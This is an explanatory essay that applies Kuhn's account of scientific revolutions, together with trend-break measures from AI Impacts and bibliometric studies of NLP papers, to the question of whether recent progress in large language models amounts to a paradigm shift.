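# Is recent progress in AI a paradigm shift or a continuation? The arguments, and the sociology of resistance to such claims

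## Kuhn's account of scientific change and the AI systems in dispute

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), philosophers and other scientists disagree about whether recent progress in AI is a paradigm shift or a continuation of earlier trends. The dispute is mainly about large language models, which are computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can now write software, analyse data and work on a technical problem for days. Some experts think these systems break with what came before, while others see old methods running on much bigger computers. They also disagree about why some people doubt that a shift has occurred. The doubters may have weighed the evidence and found it weak, or they may be resisting, as earlier scientists did, an idea that would make their knowledge less valuable.

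The phrase "paradigm shift" goes back to Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and then a philosopher of science. People now apply it to almost any large change, but Kuhn meant something narrower. Much of the argument about AI depends on which meaning the speaker intends.

### Paradigms, puzzles and revolutions

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued against the textbook picture of science, in which each generation adds facts and laws to a growing stockpile. The central idea came to him in 1958–59, during a year at a research centre full of social scientists, where he noticed how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and astronomers rarely had such disagreements, though he doubted that they had firmer answers. He decided that they had a paradigm, an achievement so widely recognised that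 a community takes from it both its problems and its idea of what a solution looks like.

The solved problem at the centre of a paradigm is an exemplar, and Kuhn thought scientists learn things from exemplars that no rule could teach them. He illustrated this with Newton's second law, f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration). A student who has memorised the formula cannot yet do much with it, because each situation needs its own version. For a body in free fall it becomes

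mg = m(d²s/dt²),

and for a simple pendulum

mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²),

where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, s the distance fallen, t the time, l the length of the pendulum and θ its angle from the vertical. Students learn to write the right version by working problems until they can see a new one as similar to one they have already solved. Researchers do much the same. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he came to see the pendulum as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a bundle of Galileo's ideal ones, and Daniel Bernoulli worked out the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the water as Huygens had treated the pendulum.

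In Kuhn's account, most research is normal science, which extends a paradigm without questioning it. He compared it to puzzle-solving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* explains that someone doing a crossword can reasonably hope to finish it by familiar methods, and that success depends mainly on the solver's ability. Scientists doing normal science do not test their basic theory. When a result contradicts it, they explain the result away or set it aside if they can. Kuhn defended this practice because only people who know precisely what to expect can notice that something has gone wrong, and a community that dropped its theory at every odd result would never push any theory far enough to find its limits.

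An anomaly is a result that contradicts what the paradigm leads researchers to expect. Ordinary research eventually resolves most anomalies. If troublesome ones accumulate, or if one of them casts doubt on an instrument that everybody uses, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. They then propose competing versions of the old theory, and sometimes a rival to it. A scientific revolution is the community's move to the rival. This move usually involves what philosophers call Kuhn-loss, in which the new paradigm leaves unexplained something that the old one explained. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, had an explanation for why metals resemble one another. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen chemistry had none, and chemists stopped asking the question for much of the nineteenth century.

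Choosing between paradigms is hard because of what Kuhn called incommensurability, a term from geometry. No unit of length measures both the side and the diagonal of a square exactly, though anyone can see which is longer. Two paradigms can likewise lack a common measure and still be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three strands in Kuhn's account. First, standards change. Newton's gravity acted across empty space without a mechanism, which many people in the seventeenth century considered a defect, but later physicists, who took Newton as their model, accepted the same feature in the law of electrical attraction. Second, training affects what people observe, so Galileo saw a pendulum where a follower of Aristotle saw a body falling slowly under constraint. Third, words change their meaning, so the two sides partly talk past each other.

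### From Ptolemy to Copernicus

Kuhn's most famous case comes from astronomy. In the second century, Claudius Ptolemy computed the positions of the planets by assuming that the earth stands still at the centre of the universe. In his model, each planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle. These computations were the exemplar for some fourteen centuries of normal science. Their predictions were good but never perfect, and astronomers could always reduce the remaining discrepancies by adjusting the circles.

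According to Kuhn, the anomalies grew into a crisis only slowly. He writes that astronomy's complexity increased much faster than its accuracy, and that correcting an error in one place tended to produce one in another. Domenico da Novara, who worked with Nicolaus Copernicus, held that such a cumbersome system could not be true of nature. Public pressure for a better calendar made the problem more urgent. In 1543 Copernicus published a system with the sun at the centre and the earth among the planets. Some people called him mad, and Kuhn thought they were not simply wrong, because part of what they meant by "earth" was that it did not move. To accept a moving earth, they had to change what they meant by both "earth" and "motion".

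Copernicus predicted planetary positions hardly better than Ptolemy had, and he won few converts for almost a century after his death. Astronomers were persuaded by later work. Johannes Kepler's Rudolphine tables were far more accurate than any computed from Ptolemy's theory, and Galileo saw through the telescope that Venus passes through phases like the moon's. In *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse*, the astronomer and historian Owen Gingerich credits the phases of Venus with shifting opinion towards Copernicus, and asks for some sympathy towards those who withheld judgement until they had such evidence. Kuhn quoted the physicist Max Planck's gloomier view that new theories win because their opponents die.

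The crisis in this story may never have happened. In an earlier paper, *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), Gingerich calculated where the planets were in the sixteenth century and compared the results with the published tables of the time. The tables of Johannes Stoeffler, who followed Ptolemy, sometimes misplaced Mars by as much as 5 degrees, but Copernican tables were still nearly 5 degrees out in 1625. Astronomers had not been piling more epicycles onto Ptolemy's system either. Gingerich recomputed the thirteenth-century Alfonsine Tables and found that they used the system Ptolemy had set out around the year 150, with a single epicycle for each outer planet. Stoeffler's predictions matched them closely. Counting only the circles that determine the longitudes of the sun, moon and planets, Copernicus needed 18 and Ptolemy 15. Gingerich concluded that an aesthetic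 insight had moved Copernicus, whose system fixes the sizes of the planetary orbits relative to one another.

These figures seem to refute the claim that astronomy's complexity had grown much faster than its accuracy. They count less against the weaker claim that some good astronomers were dissatisfied, for which Novara is evidence. The large errors after 1543 show only that Copernicus did not fix the problem, as Kuhn had said. Kuhn retreated a little in a 1969 postscript, where he called crisis the usual prelude to a revolution but no longer an absolute requirement. He added that a new instrument from one specialty can set off a crisis in another. Critics have gone further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the discovery of the structure of DNA transformed biology, though it came out of ordinary research and revised no existing paradigm. The lack of a prior crisis is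 therefore weak evidence that a field has had no revolution.

### What "paradigm" means

Kuhn's term "paradigm" caused trouble from the start. In *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970), Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, who sympathised with his project, counted twenty-one uses of the word in his book. Kuhn reported her count as at least twenty-two. Masterman grouped the uses by whether the word meant a view of the world, the habits of a scientific community, or an artefact that people use to solve puzzles. She thought the artefact sense was the philosophically important one. She also credited Kuhn with the original observation that a paradigm can function before there is any theory to go with it.

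The 1969 postscript was partly an answer to her. Kuhn blamed most of the variety in his uses of "paradigm" on loose writing and kept two senses. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, which he renamed the disciplinary matrix. It includes formulas that nobody in the group disputes, such as f = ma; models, such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls; values, such as accuracy and simplicity; and exemplars, which are model solutions. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is just an exemplar. Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms* reports that Kuhn later regretted letting a word for model solutions spread to "the whole bloody tradition". It is least confusing to use "paradigm" for the achievements, methods and standards that a community shares and "exemplar" for the individual model solution.

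Kuhn also used the postscript to clarify that he was not interested only in upheavals on the scale of Copernicus or Einstein, as readers had assumed. He stressed that a paradigm belongs to a group of practitioners before it belongs to a subject, and that the typical group has perhaps a hundred members. A revolution might involve fewer than twenty-five people and seem minor to outsiders. Anyone who claims that a revolution has occurred should therefore say which group it occurred in.

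### Popper and Lakatos

Kuhn's contemporaries most often contrasted him with the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could prove it wrong. Popper thought that good scientists try to refute their own theories, and that one reproducible contrary result is enough to refute a theory. Kuhn objected that every important theory in history has fitted the facts only more or less, so Popper's rule would have required scientists to reject them all. He argued that scientists instead compare two rival theories and ask which fits the facts better.

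Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian refugee who joined Popper's department at the London School of Economics, tried to keep what was right in both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imre Lakatos*, he held that scientists work within research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of central claims, which its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they revise freely. Logic permits this because the core and belt imply observations only in combination. If an expected observation fails to appear, something in the combination is false, but logic alone can't identify which part. For example, if the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Nobody detected such a shift for nearly three centuries after 1543, but Copernicans continued to hold that the earth moves.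 In 1838, better telescopes and measuring techniques revealed the shift, which was minute.

This could easily become an excuse for never admitting defeat, so Lakatos needed a test to prevent that. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new and unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict that a comet seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did. A programme is degenerating if its members only explain surprises after the event, or if their bold predictions keep failing. Lakatos considered Marxism an example. Degenerating programmes can recover, so the verdict is always provisional.

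The three accounts lead to different ways of judging a new approach. A follower of Popper would ask both doubters and enthusiasts what result would change their minds. Lakatos would track whose surprising predictions came true. Kuhn expected that neither side could prove its case, but he did not think argument was useless. In his view, scientists on both sides of a revolution value accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but disagree about how much weight each deserves and which theory better satisfies it.

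### The successive approaches to AI

The language models now in dispute came after several other approaches to AI, which overlapped in time. Machine translation is a convenient example because researchers have tried nearly all of these approaches on it.

From the 1950s into the 1980s, the leading approach to AI was to write rules by hand. Programmers and linguists gave the computer a dictionary and a grammar, and the program applied them. "Expert systems" did the same with the knowledge of doctors or engineers. People could follow every step of the reasoning, but real language kept departing from the rules, and each fix required more rules.

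Statistical learning replaced rules with examples. Around 1990, researchers at IBM had a program use the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, to estimate how likely each French word was to correspond to each English one. The researchers gave the program no grammar, though they still decided what it should count.

Deep neural networks removed much of that remaining handiwork. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in successive layers; a "deep" network has many layers. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Over millions of examples, the network comes to detect useful features of the data that no person specified. The basic idea dates from the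 1950s and was sharply disputed in 1969, but it came to dominate AI only after 2012, when faster chips and larger datasets were available.

A language model is a program, nowadays a neural network, that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be a word or a piece of one.) Training adjusts the weights to make the average error over N words as small as possible:

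L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁).

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, wᵢ, given all the words before it. A word given a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a word given one hundredth adds about 4.6. Pretraining means training the model this way on a very large and general body of text before adapting it to a particular job. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. A pretrained model can translate though nobody built it to, because predicting the next word of a French version of an English sentence requires getting the French right.

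Since about 2022 companies have added a further training stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may reflect which of two answers people preferred, which is how developers turned language models into helpful chatbots. It may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. From 2024 onwards, training with automatic checks led models to write out long intermediate working before answering, and developers call these reasoning models. An agent is such a model connected to tools. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, repeating this until the job is finished. For example, an agent can find all the English text in a piece of software, translate it, run the program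 and repair the buttons that no longer fit. These systems are still neural networks that were first trained to predict words.

The strongest systems of December 2026 are agents of this kind. One of them is Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November. It can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and direct more than a thousand subordinate agents, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. On the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's, it scored 41.3%, against 17.9% for Anthropic's previous Fable model and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, it scored 49.1%, up from 32.4%. It scored 89.3% on a test of operating an ordinary computer and,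 using tools, 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic diverts many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models because it considers this one capable of helping people build biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks.

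## Three different claims: new paradigm, trend break, difference in kind

Someone who says that AI has had a paradigm shift may mean that researchers now work in a new way, that some measure of progress has jumped, or that the new systems can do things their predecessors could not do at all. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, and two people who argue without saying which they mean can both be right. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes rather than about the technologies themselves. That may well be true of predictions, but claims about what has already happened are easier to settle because each of the three has its own test.

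### The three claims and their tests

A research community has a new paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, when its shared methods, exemplars and standards change. Testing the claim means naming the community and comparing its work before and after the supposed change. If newcomers still learn the same methods, researchers imitate the same exemplars, and reviewers accept the same sort of result as success, the paradigm has not changed, however good the results have become.

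A trend break happens when a measured quantity departs from the path its past values would have predicted. Researchers can test for one by extending the earlier values forward and seeing how far the new value lies from the line. The claim has no definite meaning until someone names the quantity, such as the error rate on a particular test, because AI as a whole has no trend.

A difference in kind is a change in what a system is or can do. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler, in *Intellect* (reissued 2020), contrasted it with a difference in degree. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, like two runways of different lengths, and in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. So the test is whether a scale of "more or less" fully describes the difference. Even a large gap is a difference in degree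 if intermediate cases are possible but happen to be missing.

This third claim is weaker than it sounds. In *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968), Judith Economos of the RAND Corporation noted that, under Adler's definitions, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Some differences in kind may also depend on how people describe things. For example, a gas has a temperature and a single molecule has none, but only because physicists do not define temperature for single molecules. So anyone who says that new AI systems differ in kind from old ones has to name the property, show that the old systems lacked it, and explain why it matters.

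### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, measures a jump by how early it came. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation, which amounts to this:

size of jump in years = (progress since the last measurement ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last measurement.

Suppose a test score has been rising by 2 points a year and then rises by 30 points in a single year. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 15 years. It took one, so the score is 14 years ahead of its trend.

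For a quantity that grows by multiplication, one counts doublings instead. Suppose something has been doubling every year and reaches 16 times the value expected for that date. Since 16 = 2⁴, it is four doublings, or 4 years, ahead. The elapsed time doesn't need to be subtracted, because the expected value already allows for it.

The George Washington Bridge in New York is a real example of a trend break, which Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts discusses in *Description vs simulated prediction* (2020). Between 1826 and 1929, the longest suspension span in the world grew from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken well over a century at the earlier rate.

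Whether a development breaks a trend depends on the shape one assumes for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ships had been growing exponentially, it was some 400 years early. But a hyperbola, a curve that heads for infinity at a definite date, fits the record for warships better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

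Trend breaks are harder to measure when the trend is short. AlexNet, the neural network that won a famous image-labelling contest in 2012, got 16.4% of the images wrong, while every other entrant in the contest's first three years got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it 3 years ahead of trend on the raw error rate, 4 years ahead on the logarithm of that rate and 6 years ahead on its reciprocal. The contest had run for only two years before AlexNet, which was too little data to determine the right scale.

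A trend can also break without a jump, by becoming steeper. If the test score that used to gain 2 points a year starts to gain 6, it will be 2 years ahead of the old line after one year and 10 years ahead after five, though no single result looks dramatic. AI Impacts' measure easily misses this, because AI Impacts generally starts a new trend line at the third point once growth seems to have sped up. For example, the land speed record went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour each year to gaining 164 around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, yet no record was as much as ten years early when measured against a single straight line through all the records.

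Finally, the formula doesn't work when a quantity starts from zero. The first scooter of a given brand represents infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand, because there was no earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such cases separately and argues that they are rarely important, because anything important would also show up in some broader quantity that people were already measuring. An entirely new ability also starts from zero. It may be a difference in kind, but one can't say how far ahead of trend it is without a broader measure.

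### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts used this measure to survey the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group collected about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, and found usable data on 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, book production, explosives and the temperatures at which materials superconduct (carry electricity without resistance). It then looked for points at least ten years ahead of trend. It called a jump "large" if the new point was at least a century ahead, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie plainly outside it.

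They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, and 39 of those were large. Most of the 88 came from data too sparse or erratic to show clearly where the trend was going. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused them. Katja Grace describes the ten in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020): the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German weapon of the First World War), the first intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

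About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had at least one large, robust jump at some point. In any given year, though, a trend had on average about a one in a thousand chance of such a jump, and these jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in the data. These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump.

The essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to remove that bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Its author judged that 12 of them had undergone a big discontinuity and guessed that about 4 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. The sample is fairer, but the judgements are less rigorous because they rest mostly on each technology's Wikipedia entry. Both studies suggest that big discontinuities are uncommon but not extremely rare.

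Neither study shows that jumps and importance go together. Penicillin caused no jump of ten years or more in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. Grace also found that jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other kinds of trend, averaging 4.6 per trend against 0.7 for the others. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. This was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

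Major inventions seem to steepen a trend more often than they cause an isolated jump. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, though AI Impacts found no robust jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those, a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is some reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

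The hundred-year threshold needs adjustment before it is applied to AI. When a quantity doubles every 25 years, a sixteenfold leap puts it a century ahead. When it doubles every year, the same leap puts it only 4 years ahead, and a century's lead would take a leap by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, roughly a million trillion trillion. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a secret project suddenly spending a trillion dollars on an AI model when the largest projects cost about a hundred million. At the rate AI computing was then growing, this ten-thousandfold leap would have come slightly less than four years early. The absence of century-long jumps in a fast-moving field is therefore poor evidence that nothing sudden has happened there.

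### Cases in which the claims come apart

Suppose a stove heats a pan of water at a constant rate. The total energy supplied rises in a straight line, with no trend break, but at 100 °C the water starts turning into steam, which, unlike liquid water, expands to fill its container. Adler counted this as a difference in kind, but a "superficial" one, because a difference of degree in the motion of the molecules explains it. Economos put the idea in symbols. If P is the underlying quantity and N a threshold, then P(y) < N < P(x) explains why x has a certain property and y lacks it.

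Adler called a difference in kind "radical" when no such threshold explains it. He thought the human intellect might be an example, but could offer no other with confidence. He called the rest "superficial", a misleading word because these differences can still be important, as the difference between water and steam is in a steam engine. Boiling water also shows why a claim of a trend break has to name the quantity. While the water boils, the energy supplied stays on its trend line, but the temperature leaves its own because it stops rising. Existing physics explains all of this, so it doesn't amount to a new paradigm.

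Suppose a program does some job at an eighth of human speed and doubles its speed every year. It will match people after three years and be eight times as fast after six, without leaving its trend. Something close to this happened in chess. Players have Elo ratings, and each additional 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's expected score relative to the opponent's by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the best program on a Swedish rating list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It finds a nearly straight line, whose most notable jump was only four years ahead of trend.

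In the middle of that period, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. (Deep Blue was not on the Swedish list, which rates programs on standard hardware.) AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond that of any human. Being able to beat the world champion is a difference of degree, because a rating describes it completely, even though it sounds like a property that a program either has or lacks. Crossing the human level mattered a great deal to chess players and the newspapers, but the trend did not change, and nobody could tell from the ratings alone whether programmers had changed their methods.

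The reverse can also happen, when a community adopts a new way of working that at first performs no better than the old. Copernicus is the classic case. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the observed positions of planets beside the positions each theory predicted. *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* reports that Ptolemy's theory came closer for Venus and Saturn, and Copernicus's for Mars and Jupiter. Five years later the astronomer Cyprian von Leowitz told Tycho that Copernicus did better on solar eclipses and Ptolemy on lunar ones. A plot of the accuracy of the best predictions would have shown no break in the trend, though a paradigm shift had begun. In electronics, the MOSFET, a type of transistor, was worse than the established type in its first years but turned out to be much easier to miniaturise.

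### Surprise and discontinuity

People often treat their own surprise as evidence of a trend break. Korzekwa separates two questions: how a technology actually progressed, and how well people at the time could have predicted it. The second transatlantic cable, laid in 1866, was 1,335 years ahead of AI Impacts' trend for message speed. But the first cable had worked very badly, and telegraph engineers knew how well an ordinary cable performed, so a sensible forecaster would have been wondering when somebody would pay for another attempt. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone watching rockets improve could have foreseen a jump in how fast a weapon could be delivered across the Atlantic.

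Smooth progress can also surprise people who have not been following it. One commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* asked whether progress in large ships was "continuous" from the point of view of the Aztecs. The commenter concluded that continuity is almost useless for thinking about the risks of AI, since what matters is whether change outruns people's ability to react. This is a good argument for studying how ready people are, but the shipbuilders' progress was still gradual.

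Secrecy or a mistaken view of the trend can also cause surprise. When aeroplanes arrived, steamship crossings of the Atlantic seemed to be speeding up exponentially, and only later data showed that the improvement had been linear. The first non-stop flight came about 500 years ahead of the linear trend, but forecasters who had believed in the exponential would have been wrong by much less. Finding out whether a paradigm, a trend or a kind of ability has changed still requires examining the researchers' methods, the measurements or the system itself, respectively. This is also true when experts were not surprised, because a jump can be predicted.

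## Has AI research changed its paradigm?

Kuhn's criteria apply to a community, and the AI community with the best records is natural language processing, which tries to make computers handle human language. Its researchers helped invent large language models and were among the first whose work the models disrupted. Their online archive of conference and journal papers, the ACL Anthology, lets anyone count what changed and when. Between about 2013 and 2026, they changed the solutions they imitate, their tools, their problems and the way they train students, but their standards of success changed less. This amounts to a new paradigm in Kuhn's sense, though it took most of a decade to arrive, and much of it was in place before ChatGPT.

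### Exemplars and tools

In 2013 a typical project dealt with one task. To write a program that could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, researchers collected reviews, paid people to label them, decided which features of the text might matter and trained a model that could do nothing else. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a pretrained network that researchers could "fine-tune", or train a little further on examples of their task. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, often made fine-tuning unnecessary, because a user could describe the task in a few lines of English. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers, including Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania, who described trying GPT-3 on the subjects of recent students' dissertations and finding that work that had taken a student five years now looked like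 it would take a month.

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 and checked their recollections against the ACL Anthology. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the Anthology cited BERT, though some surely did so without using it. Only two other papers had ever been cited by more than a fifth of a year's papers, and neither reached 30%.

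Researchers also reshaped their problems to suit the new models. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "paradigm" more narrowly than Kuhn did, to mean a way of formulating a task. It follows a set of tasks from 2012 to 2021 and finds that switches between formulations became more frequent after pretrained models appeared, because researchers recast tasks into forms that the models handled well. Kuhn thought scientists used exemplars this way, learning to see a new problem as a version of a solved one, as Huygens did with his pendulum. Language researchers likewise learned to see summaries, translations and answers to questions as texts for a model to complete.

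Their tools changed at the same time. Researchers used to write most of their own software, and one of Gururaja's interviewees remembered spending about 90% of the time re-implementing other people's papers. By the early 2020s most of the field shared a few free software libraries and the same pretrained models. A new student could start producing results in a few weeks instead of six months. But people tended to choose whatever method the software made easy, which Gururaja and colleagues call a "software lottery". Some of the strongest models were also available only as a paid service, so researchers were studying systems they could neither build nor inspect. One interviewee compared them to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that many physicists share because it is too expensive to duplicate. Most of the other interviewees doubted that experiments on a company's closed model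 were good science.

### The changing meaning of "language model"

Kuhn thought that words change meaning in a revolution. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, looked for such a change in the phrase "language model". They collected 7,650 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2023, listed 103 models with the help of an AI system, and counted how often each paper named them. The share of papers that used the phrase "language model" or a common abbreviation of it rose from 35% to 84%.

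Meanwhile, the models the phrase referred to changed. Between 2020 and 2023, BERT and its descendants fell from 55% to 25% of all mentions of named models at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences. The GPT family rose from 5% to 30%, and recurrent networks, an older design, fell from 20% to 2%. Zhu and Rzeszotarski compare the phrase to the ship of Theseus, which kept its name while its owners replaced it plank by plank.

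This is a weaker change than the one Kuhn saw in the word "earth", because the definition of "language model" has stayed roughly the same and a researcher from 2013 would understand it. Researchers are more likely to misunderstand each other about what such a program can do. At EMNLP 2023, the average paper used the general phrase "language model" 168% more often than the spread of the topic alone would predict, but named particular models no more often than in 2020. In the papers that used the phrase least, BERT and its descendants still accounted for more than 40% of the model names. Two specialists could therefore both write about "language models" and mean systems with very different abilities.

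### Problems, standards and students

The field's problems changed as well. *Drift Inspector* (Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract separate claims about each paper's contributions from the abstracts of 748 EMNLP papers per year from 2020 to 2025, then grouped the 16,576 claims by subject. The share of papers that contributed to parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) fell from 5.1% to 0.1%. Machine translation, dialogue and question answering each lost about four percentage points. Work that combined language with images tripled its share, work on agents grew tenfold, and a new group of papers appeared on how language models reason. The 15 main changes kept the same direction when a different model extracted the claims, and also under 36 different grouping settings. The figures cover only abstracts from a single conference.

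ChatGPT can't have started the decline in parsing, which had already fallen to 1.6% by 2022, in papers written before ChatGPT came out that November.

A change of topic doesn't by itself make a new paradigm. In *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?*, Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio (2025) looked for a paradigm shift, in Kuhn's sense, in the neighbouring field of crowdsourcing, in which researchers study how to distribute small tasks among many people online. They converted the titles of 250 papers from 2013 to 2024 into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how far the average moved each year. From 2018 the average drifted gradually towards cooperation between people and AI. They concluded that this was not a paradigm shift, but conceded that nobody knows how big a jump would count as one.

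Language research has a better claim to a paradigm shift because its methods changed along with its topics. *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research* (Pramanick, Hou and colleagues, 2023) uses software to identify the tasks, methods, datasets and metrics in 55,366 papers from 1979 to 2022, and estimates which of them most changed the attention researchers paid to each of 16 tasks. Between 2003 and 2017, some kind of neural network was the main influence on two tasks. Between 2018 and 2022, neural networks, transformers or pretrained models were the main influence on eight.

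That is evidence that methods changed, but it doesn't show when, because Pramanick and colleagues chose the boundaries between periods themselves. Some of the rankings are also very close. For machine translation after 2018, transformers ranked first with an estimated effect of 0.2515, and METEOR, a measure of translation quality, ranked second with 0.2507. Their general finding, that tasks and methods influence the field most and measures of success have little influence, deserves more trust than any single ranking.

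The standards of success have changed before. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that in the 1980s people impressed their peers by demonstrating something no machine had done before. Benchmarks, standard tests with a numerical score, became the norm around 2000, when the field had grown too large for everyone to know everyone and DARPA, the American military's research agency, began to ask for yearly results. Pretrained models have made benchmarks obsolete faster. Researchers spent about twenty years improving their scores at labelling parts of speech, but newer benchmarks last a few years or even months. Nearly all the interviewees found benchmarks increasingly inadequate, but they also said a better score was still the only result reviewers accepted without further justification.

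The break was sharper for students. Some doctoral candidates formed support groups after ChatGPT appeared, and many had to find new topics. Supervisors who used to make students build a method from scratch stopped doing so because the methods had become too complicated. Other teachers now show people with no background in computer science how to build a language application by writing instructions to a model. The field had 715 published authors in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022. The number of newcomers had been growing exponentially since the mid-2010s, so a large share of the field's members have probably never worked in the old way.

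The new paradigm also brought a Kuhn-loss. A parser that uses an explicit grammar shows which rule connects which words. A pretrained model usually handles the sentence better, but nobody can read such an explanation from its weights, and fewer people now ask for one. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that one can recognise a paradigm shift by the questions people stop asking. He used to work mainly on whether a sentence expressed positive or negative emotion, a problem the field once considered central and now treats as peripheral. Some of the old questions remain, since Karimov and colleagues still found claims about parsing in 2025, scattered among other subjects.

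### Dhar's case for a new paradigm

In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) makes the most explicit argument that pretrained models are a new paradigm. He divides the history of AI since the late 1960s into four paradigms, each with its own exemplar, and argues that researchers moved to the next paradigm when a bottleneck held them up.

| Paradigm | Exemplar | Main bottleneck |
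|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Rules that people write down | Getting reliable knowledge out of experts |
| Machine learning | Relationships learned from labelled examples | Choosing features and labelling data by hand |
| Deep learning | A many-layered network that finds its own features | A separate model for each application |
| General intelligence | A pretrained deep network | Still open; Dhar names common sense |

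Dhar illustrates the last step with pneumonia. To predict which patients had the disease, a hospital used to train a model on its own cases, and the model might not work at another hospital. A pretrained model can combine what it has learned about pneumonia, other diseases and other places, and apply it to situations that nobody trained it for. In Dhar's view, AI has changed from a collection of applications into a general-purpose technology that people configure for each use.

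The strength of this argument is that Dhar names an exemplar for each period, as Kuhn's account requires, and the evidence from language research supports his choice for the last period. He weakens the argument by adding that pretrained models understand the world. Many researchers dispute this claim, and the argument doesn't need it, because a community can organise its work around a device without agreeing on what the device understands.

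### Science or engineering

Dhar also cites Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who called the subject a "science of the artificial". Kuhn was writing about people who describe nature, such as physicists, so his scheme may not fit AI researchers, who try to build something. Perhaps they have just adopted a better tool, as builders did when they went from timber to steel.

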